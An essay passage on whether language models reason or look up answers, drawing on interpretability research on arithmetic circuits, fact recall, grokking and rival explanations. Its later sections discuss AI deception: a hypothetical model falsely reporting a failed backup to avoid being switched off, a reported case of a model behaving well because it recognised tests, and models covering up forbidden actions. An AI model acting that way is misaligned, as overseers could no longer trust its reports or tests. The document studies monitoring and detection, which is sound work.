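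The researchers call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature, and the way the units work explains why a network needs such things. A unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose we want one unit to recognise every pair of digits that sums to 5. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is its total for the digits *a* and *b*, then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4),

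because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The unit would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which are wrong. The network therefore needs a step in between, with units for particular combinations of digits.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98. Its estimate of the sum's size was still about right, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. The pattern isn't exact, since suppressing the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

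Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active outside written sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval of about 39 minutes started at minute 6, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 would have come out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

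This lookup does part of a calculation. The child who adds with a pencil and a table of 200 entries uses her table in much the same way, except that she carries a 1, while Claude combines the last digit with an estimate. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the child's method, including carrying the 1.

### Networks that memorised first

Researchers can study how a general method replaces memorized answers in small networks, because they can follow the training from the start. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers that first memorized their training examples, got most other examples wrong, and much later began to get those right too. They called this late improvement "grokking".

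Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what had happened in one such network, which had learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 100 + 20 is 7. There are 113² = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on about 30 per cent of them. They found that the finished network treats each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. It represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry such as

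cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

It then gives the highest score to the number whose angle matches the result. It does this at several speeds of rotation at once, which makes the right answer stand out from its neighbours.

The network's outputs appeared to improve suddenly, but the rotation method had been developing gradually while the network still failed on most new sums. Accuracy rose sharply only when training removed the memorised answers, because storing them required large weights, which training penalised. For a time, the same weights contained both a general method and a store of answers to the same questions. Someone who tested only the outputs during that period would have concluded that the network had only memorised answers.

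Yetman cites related work from 2023 by Henighan and colleagues on how networks store more items than they have units. Networks that merely fit their training data store individual examples, while those that generalise store features of the examples.

### Which sport Michael Jordan played

A network can calculate a sum by following a rule, but no rule connects an athlete's name to their sport, so the network has to store that fact. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how a language model retrieves such facts. They isolated five feed-forward layers that turned a two-word name into one of three sports with 86 per cent accuracy.

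The first name and the surname reach these layers as a sum, which creates the same difficulty as in addition. A unit that is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who played basketball, must also be active for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team considered whether the model solves this as a hash map does, with early layers scrambling each full name into a pattern unlike that of any similar name and later layers looking up the sport.

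The pure hashing hypothesis, that the early layers only scramble names, was wrong. If it were true, those layers would contain no information about sports and would treat famous and unknown names alike. To look for information about sports, the team trained a simple classifier to guess the sport from the numbers at each layer. Random guesses would be right a third of the time, but the classifier was right about half the time even before the first of the five layers. Its accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Famous names also produced stronger outputs than unknown ones, even in the early layers.

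The results were consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis. The layers largely broke up the sum of first name and surname, as a hash would, but they also carried some information about the sport from the start. The team admitted that this weaker version is extremely hard to refute, and that they had mostly failed at their more ambitious goal of working out the whole mechanism.

Even this store of facts differed from an ordinary hash map. The team found a single unit that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. When they held it at its average value, the model's error on baseball players, measured by the usual training loss, rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Disabling this unit therefore affected many players, whereas erasing one cell of a memory chip loses only one stored item. But the units that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly different from those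 that mattered for eight other facts about him, much as if the model had stored each fact separately.

### Unspoken steps in newer models

The Dallas experiment changed an intermediate step and checked one question. Anthropic's researchers went further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), where they looked for a pattern inside the model for each word it might output.

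The score of a token *v* normally comes from its own list *u_v* and the model's final list *h*. The researchers wanted a similar score for the list *h_ℓ* at an earlier layer *ℓ*. They measured how small changes to *h_ℓ* alter the final lists for the current and later tokens, and averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a matrix *J_ℓ*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score is then

*u_v* · (*J_ℓ* *h_ℓ*).

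A high score means the model is inclined to output the word at some point, though not necessarily next. The averaging removes effects specific to one text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider pattern for the ant pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, and the answer changed to the predicted one in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

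Exchanging spider for ant took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging 8 for 6, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number. If the first exchange changed the answer only because the spider pattern contains a bit of "8", both exchanges should work at the same depth.

The researchers also swapped France for China inside Sonnet 4.5 while it answered different questions about France. Its answers for the capital, the language and the continent became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, points out that a single edit could change at most one of these answers if each type of question had its own stored copy of the country. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer, and doubling the strength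 of the edits raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

The France result shows that the model uses one shared pattern to answer different questions. But the word "France" was in the prompt, so the edit resembles changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the question. A flat table of countries and facts would also return Beijing if someone changed the lookup key from France to China.

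Another of the paper's experiments is closer to the cities test. The model read a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and the researchers replaced Spanish with French inside the model while it read the question. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. Across eight passages, nearly all such answers changed to match the edit. The model had worked out the language for itself, and a single change to it correctly changed several answers.

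However, when the researchers asked the same model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the edit, so it must have been using information about the language in some other form. An intervention can therefore find a variable that controls some of a model's behaviour without finding every form in which the model holds the same information.

A model can also take more than one unspoken step in a single pass. As Opus 4.5 worked on "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the list of words first, then 42 a few layers later, and 49 only near the end. Further interventions confirmed that the numbers affected the answer at those depths.

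To see what depends on these patterns in general, the researchers removed the ten strongest at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it classified the mood of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much better on school mathematics when it could write out its working. Its score on the TriviaQA test of general knowledge fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the removal affected recall as well as reasoning.

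### How much these experiments explain

Nobody has measured what share of a language model's behaviour such experiments explain, but it is probably small. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

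Part of the difficulty is that the researchers traced an imitation of the model. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a smaller model, testing cases where it was right but not very confident. The best imitation predicted the same next token as the original in only half of them. The researchers could add corrections for a particular prompt to make the outputs match exactly, but matching outputs don't guarantee a matching process, as with a transformer and its lookup table. When they made the same change in the imitation and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly differed after that.

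The method also left out much of attention. It could show what information had moved between tokens but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the tracing to explain why.

The 2026 method finds patterns only for concepts that are single tokens, and these patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. The researchers measured its 70 per cent success rate on questions they chose for having a clear unspoken step, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a model takes such steps when it writes an email.

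A few clear cases are still enough to refute the claim that a language model only ever retrieves finished answers, but they can't show whether Claude usually works as it did on the Dallas question.

### A large collection of shallow circuits

Many of these findings fit a picture in which a language model is a huge collection of shallow circuits, and the context selects which ones matter at any moment. In this picture, the model resembles a giant lookup table whose entries are small programs instead of answers. The fixed number of layers keeps any procedure within a single pass short, but the weights can hold an enormous number of them. Training changes the weights in whatever way improves the next predictions, which favours many local tricks over one general method.

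The addition circuit supports this. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". Claude estimates the size of a sum and looks up its last digit, and no part of the circuit contains the full answer until the last layers.

A model that relies on shallow circuits may still reason, because a shallow circuit can still be general. The network that learned to add on a clock had a single layer, and its method worked for sums it had never seen. The output of one short procedure can also be the input to another, as when the result of 4 + 17 goes into a multiplication. Similarly, computers run long programs using logic gates that each do something trivial.

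Selecting a procedure is also very different from selecting an answer. A pupil who sees a division sign and starts long division has in a sense looked up the procedure, but she still has to work out the quotient. There is still a fair question about how widely each circuit applies. A model with separate circuits for addition in tables, in references and in sums would be closer to a lookup table than Claude turned out to be.

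### Representation and lookup together

Yetman also cites a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick to argue that language models work partly through internal representations. They gave a model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. They then shifted all the pairings so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36 per cent, even though a memorised list of colour codes would not have helped.

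This is still evidence from outputs, whereas Yetman's definition of representation requires an internal state that helps cause the behaviour. Othello-GPT, the small transformer trained on lists of moves, has such a state. Kenneth Li and colleagues found a record of the board inside it and changed the colour of a disc in that record. The model then chose moves legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no series of legal moves can produce, so the model couldn't have been matching the position to a game from its training.

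Yetman also answers critics who think that language models work by approximate retrieval. Yetman argues that a program has to represent features of the input, such as the letters in a word, to find stored items that resemble it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes representation a rather modest achievement. It also means that finding representations in a model doesn't rule out lookup.

A model can therefore both look things up and compute. Claude can look up that Dallas is in Texas and that 6 + 9 ends in 5, then use each result to work out something else. People also rely on remembered facts for many of their inferences. A lookup in the transformer's full table differs because it returns the finished list of probabilities directly, with no intermediate step for an experimenter to change.

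## What each view implies for interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained models. A lookup table seems to contain nothing for interpretability researchers to inspect, but that may not be enough to show that it can't reason.

That could mean either that we could never verify reasoning in a table or that no reasoning occurs there. These claims differ, because someone alone doing sums in her head is reasoning even though nobody can check.

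Anyone with enough time could read every entry in the table and follow a lookup from start to finish. We can say that a single lookup has no intermediate results because we can see everything that happens in it. The argument that the table doesn't reason as the model does depends on this inspection, so it can't also depend on the table being impossible to inspect.

The table lacks a shorter explanation of why its entries are what they are. Describing how the arithmetic circuit shifts and adds explains why 7 × 8 gives 56, while describing the memory chip shows only that the cell for (7, 8) holds 56. Someone could compare the 100 cells and notice that they all hold products, but the chip would work the same way if they held random numbers.

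### A chess program that fits in a paragraph

We can be able to inspect every part of a system and still not understand it. *An Analogy for Interpretability* (Malov, 2025) describes a program that plays perfect chess by searching the whole game tree. The program marks each finished game as a win, a loss or a draw. Then it works backwards, giving each position the best result the player to move can force, until it reaches the opening position.

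A game with matches makes the method easier to follow. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. If you face one or two matches, you take them all and win. If you face three, you lose, because you have to leave one or two for your opponent. With four or five, you can leave three and win. Continuing this way produces a table of positions in which the player to move loses whenever the number of matches is a multiple of three. Anyone who notices this pattern can play perfectly with a pile of a thousand and no longer needs the table.

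Chess has 20 possible first moves, 400 possible sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three, and no computer could finish the tree of all possible games. If one did, the program would never lose, and almost anybody could understand how it works, but its opponents still couldn't follow its play. Malov says this is because the program wins by using its giant table, and people would have to hold the whole tree in their heads to interpret it.

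I think that asks too much. We understand how the program chooses a move, and can justify any choice by saying that no other move guarantees a better result. But we can't anticipate the choice without repeating the search, because nobody knows a rule for chess like the one about multiples of three. A commenter on Malov's essay points out that the chess table has low Kolmogorov complexity, as long as the program breaks ties between equally good moves by a simple rule and not at random. A short program can therefore generate the table, even though nobody can foresee its contents.

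The process view requires only the kind of understanding we have in this example, where we can see that the search program scores positions and uses those scores to score other positions, while a table of its finished moves does neither. But the example should worry anyone who hopes that interpretability will let people predict what a model will do. Malov says a model, once taken apart, may turn out to be an incomprehensible mess of facts and heuristics. The essay cites one reason for some hope, which is that training methods that penalise large weights favour simpler, more general solutions, as they did in the network that learned to add on a clock.

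### Why a behaviourist would look inside

On the process view, researchers have to look inside a system, or infer what happens there, to decide whether it reasons. If a model's process qualifies as reasoning, the model reasons and its table does not, even though their outputs are the same. On the behavioural view, either both reason or neither does, and researchers can decide which from the outputs alone.

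A behaviourist still has good reasons to study internals. The behavioural view concerns a system's outputs for every possible input, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. Suppose a model adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, with an internal lookup for last digits, and researchers find that the entry for 6 and 9 is wrong. Before testing any sums, they can predict which ones will have the wrong last digit, about two in every hundred. They may also be able to correct them all with one change.

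*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs that makes such predictions rigorous. Researchers write a program that uses the model's weights and a proposed explanation of how the model works to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Running the model on every input would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, but it would take as long as filling the full table. With a good explanation, the proof is shorter and the bound is closer to the true accuracy. For the table alone, there may be no better proof than checking the entries one by one.

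### Does explaining the model explain the table?

Claude named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by working out Texas first. This would also explain why Claude's table has "Austin" in the entry for that question, since the model went through the same steps when somebody filled the table. It doesn't explain how the table retrieves the answer. That explanation would involve a hash function and a slot, and would be the same if the entry held "Sacramento".

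An explanation of the model helps predict the table's contents. If the model wrongly places a Texan town in Oklahoma and uses that to answer other questions, the table will probably have the wrong capital, governor and state bird for the town. But the explanation doesn't help predict the effects of changing the table, because each answer there has to be corrected separately. And if engineers retrain the model to put the town in the right state, the table will keep the old answers until someone refills it with the model's new outputs.

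Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful to a model if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's at each layer. A good account of the route through Texas could be faithful to the model in both ways, but only behaviourally faithful to the table, because a lookup has no layers to match.

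*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A sentence or two about hash maps would describe the table's algorithm. To explain why the table gives the answers it does, a researcher would have to look for patterns in the entries or study the model that produced them.

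### Explanation as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. They say we understand a series of observations if we have a shorter explanation that lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can replace a list of a pendulum's positions at every moment. They most want to explain how a neural network generalises, that is, how it uses regularities in its training data to deal with new data.

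By this standard, a copy of a table explains nothing about the table, while the rule about multiples of three is an excellent explanation of the table for the matches game. A model's weights are a harder case. They take up far less space than its full table and reproduce every entry, including those for contexts nobody has tried, but they are also what we want explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can read every weight, repeat every run and change any number in the network, and still not understand why it behaves as it does.

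They therefore require an explanation to be a compression that helps people understand, which a zip file usually doesn't. This would be circular as a definition of understanding, but an explanation does have to suit its readers and their purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee that it's safe.

Some of what a model does may have no compact explanation. For example, an explanation of how a model stores which sport each athlete plays has to include something like a list.

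Ayonrinde and Jaburi also worry about "alien concepts", which would matter to a model's computation but be incomprehensible to humans. They conjecture that people with enough time and good enough tools could understand everything important about how such systems behave, but leave arguments for this to future work. Malov's chess program suggests that a system without alien concepts could still be incomprehensible, since the program uses no concept more difficult than winning, losing and drawing, yet we can't understand its play.

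### Many explanations of one small network

The process view faces another difficulty if several incompatible accounts of a network all pass researchers' tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such accounts in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Simple logic gates can do this in several ways. One is to count, by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both:

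(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B).

Another is to match the inputs against the two pairs that should give 1:

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

The two formulas always give the same outputs, but their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are 1, both brackets are 1 in the counting formula and 0 in the matching formula.

Méloux and colleagues tested every possible subnetwork by removing all the other neurons and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 535.8 ways per subnetwork to read the neurons as logic gates that always fitted the numbers in the network.

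A neuron could have more than one reading. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.3 as a 1, and an AND gate if we count only values above 0.7.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could be carrying out the steps. This time they tested each match by intervention, requiring every change to a step in the algorithm to have the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in all. Together, the two searches produced 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another.

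As the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma depends on substituting one system for another, but here the rival accounts describe the same network. This could be a serious problem for the process view. The matching formula is in effect a small lookup table, since it compares the inputs with two stored pairs and returns 1 if either fits. If the counting and matching formulas both passed every test on one network, a process theorist couldn't say whether the network calculates XOR or looks it up.

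XOR makes this confusion unusually easy, however, because it has only four possible inputs, so a table of it is as small as a calculation. A language model has far too many inputs to store an answer for each, so nobody can interpret the whole model as such a table. Incompatible accounts of what the model calculates may still fit the evidence, but a process theorist doesn't have to choose between them if they all include intermediate results that the model uses for many inputs. Anyone who requires Pylyshyn's strong equivalence does have to choose, because strong equivalence depends on which algorithm the model uses.

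Researchers have since found similar problems in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that explanations are still not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but that circuits made of different parts can be interchangeable in function. Some explanations that seem to compete may therefore describe versions of the same mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

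Some explanations of a network may not describe anything it has learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Researchers who think they have found reasoning inside a model should therefore check whether the same method finds it in an untrained one.

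Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each model has a single true explanation. They argue that an account that predicts the activity at every layer is probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. The XOR results weaken this argument by showing that thousands of incompatible accounts can succeed. This needn't trouble a behaviourist, because if the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations may do equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

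### Harm, aims and deception

Claims about harmful outputs don't depend on which view of reasoning is right. A program used to shut down a hospital's computers does the same damage whether it came from the model or the table. A filter that detects the program in the model's output will also detect it in the table's, and a test that elicits it from the model will also elicit it from the table.

The two views can disagree about a system's aims, including whether it is deceptive. Suppose a model reports to an inspector that a backup succeeded when it failed. On a process view of deception, this was a lie only if something inside the model represented the failure and helped to cause the false report. Otherwise it may have been a mistake. The table returns the same sentence, but its lookup represents the failure only by matching the text of the key, so on this view the table isn't lying. A behaviourist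 can instead define deception by a pattern of answers, such as reporting failures correctly when nothing depends on them and falsely when the truth would get the system switched off. The table's answers follow the same pattern, so by this definition it is as deceptive as the model.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which outputs misled the people testing a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an internal pattern linked to recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

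A behaviourist can say that the testers sampled the wrong part of the model's behaviour, because they wanted to know what it would do in real use but had seen only what it did in tests. The full table has entries for both. But the 8 per cent isn't in the table, because it comes from an altered model. It is evidence about the original model only if removing the pattern has much the same effect as putting the model in a situation it doesn't recognise as a test. This is an assumption about the model's process, though researchers could check it by writing more realistic tests.

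### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

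One reason for Anthropic's change is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to improve monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

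Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool that could help with this. They train two copies of a model together. One copy turns a list of the model's internal numbers into an English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Using the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training rewards good reconstruction and only indirectly encourages true descriptions, the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

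Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate what models have done, including attacking real people and computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context led it to act.

Monitoring a model doesn't require accepting either view of reasoning. If an internal signal predicts a harmful output, a behaviourist has good reason to use it too. Investigators can also find out which parts of the context affected an output without choosing a view. They can change part of the context and run the model again, and the lookup table would give the same result.

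Investigators need facts about a model's process to find out what it was "thinking". A behaviourist can accept those facts and deny only that they settle whether the model reasoned. Investigators need the process view when they conclude that the model lied and mean something that wouldn't be equally true of the lookup table built from its outputs.

Engineers could even give the table a monitor of this kind by running the monitor while the model filled the table and storing any warning next to the answer. A user who later retrieved a dangerous answer would also get the warning, which would be as accurate as one from the running model. The warning would describe the model's internal state when it produced the answer, perhaps years earlier.
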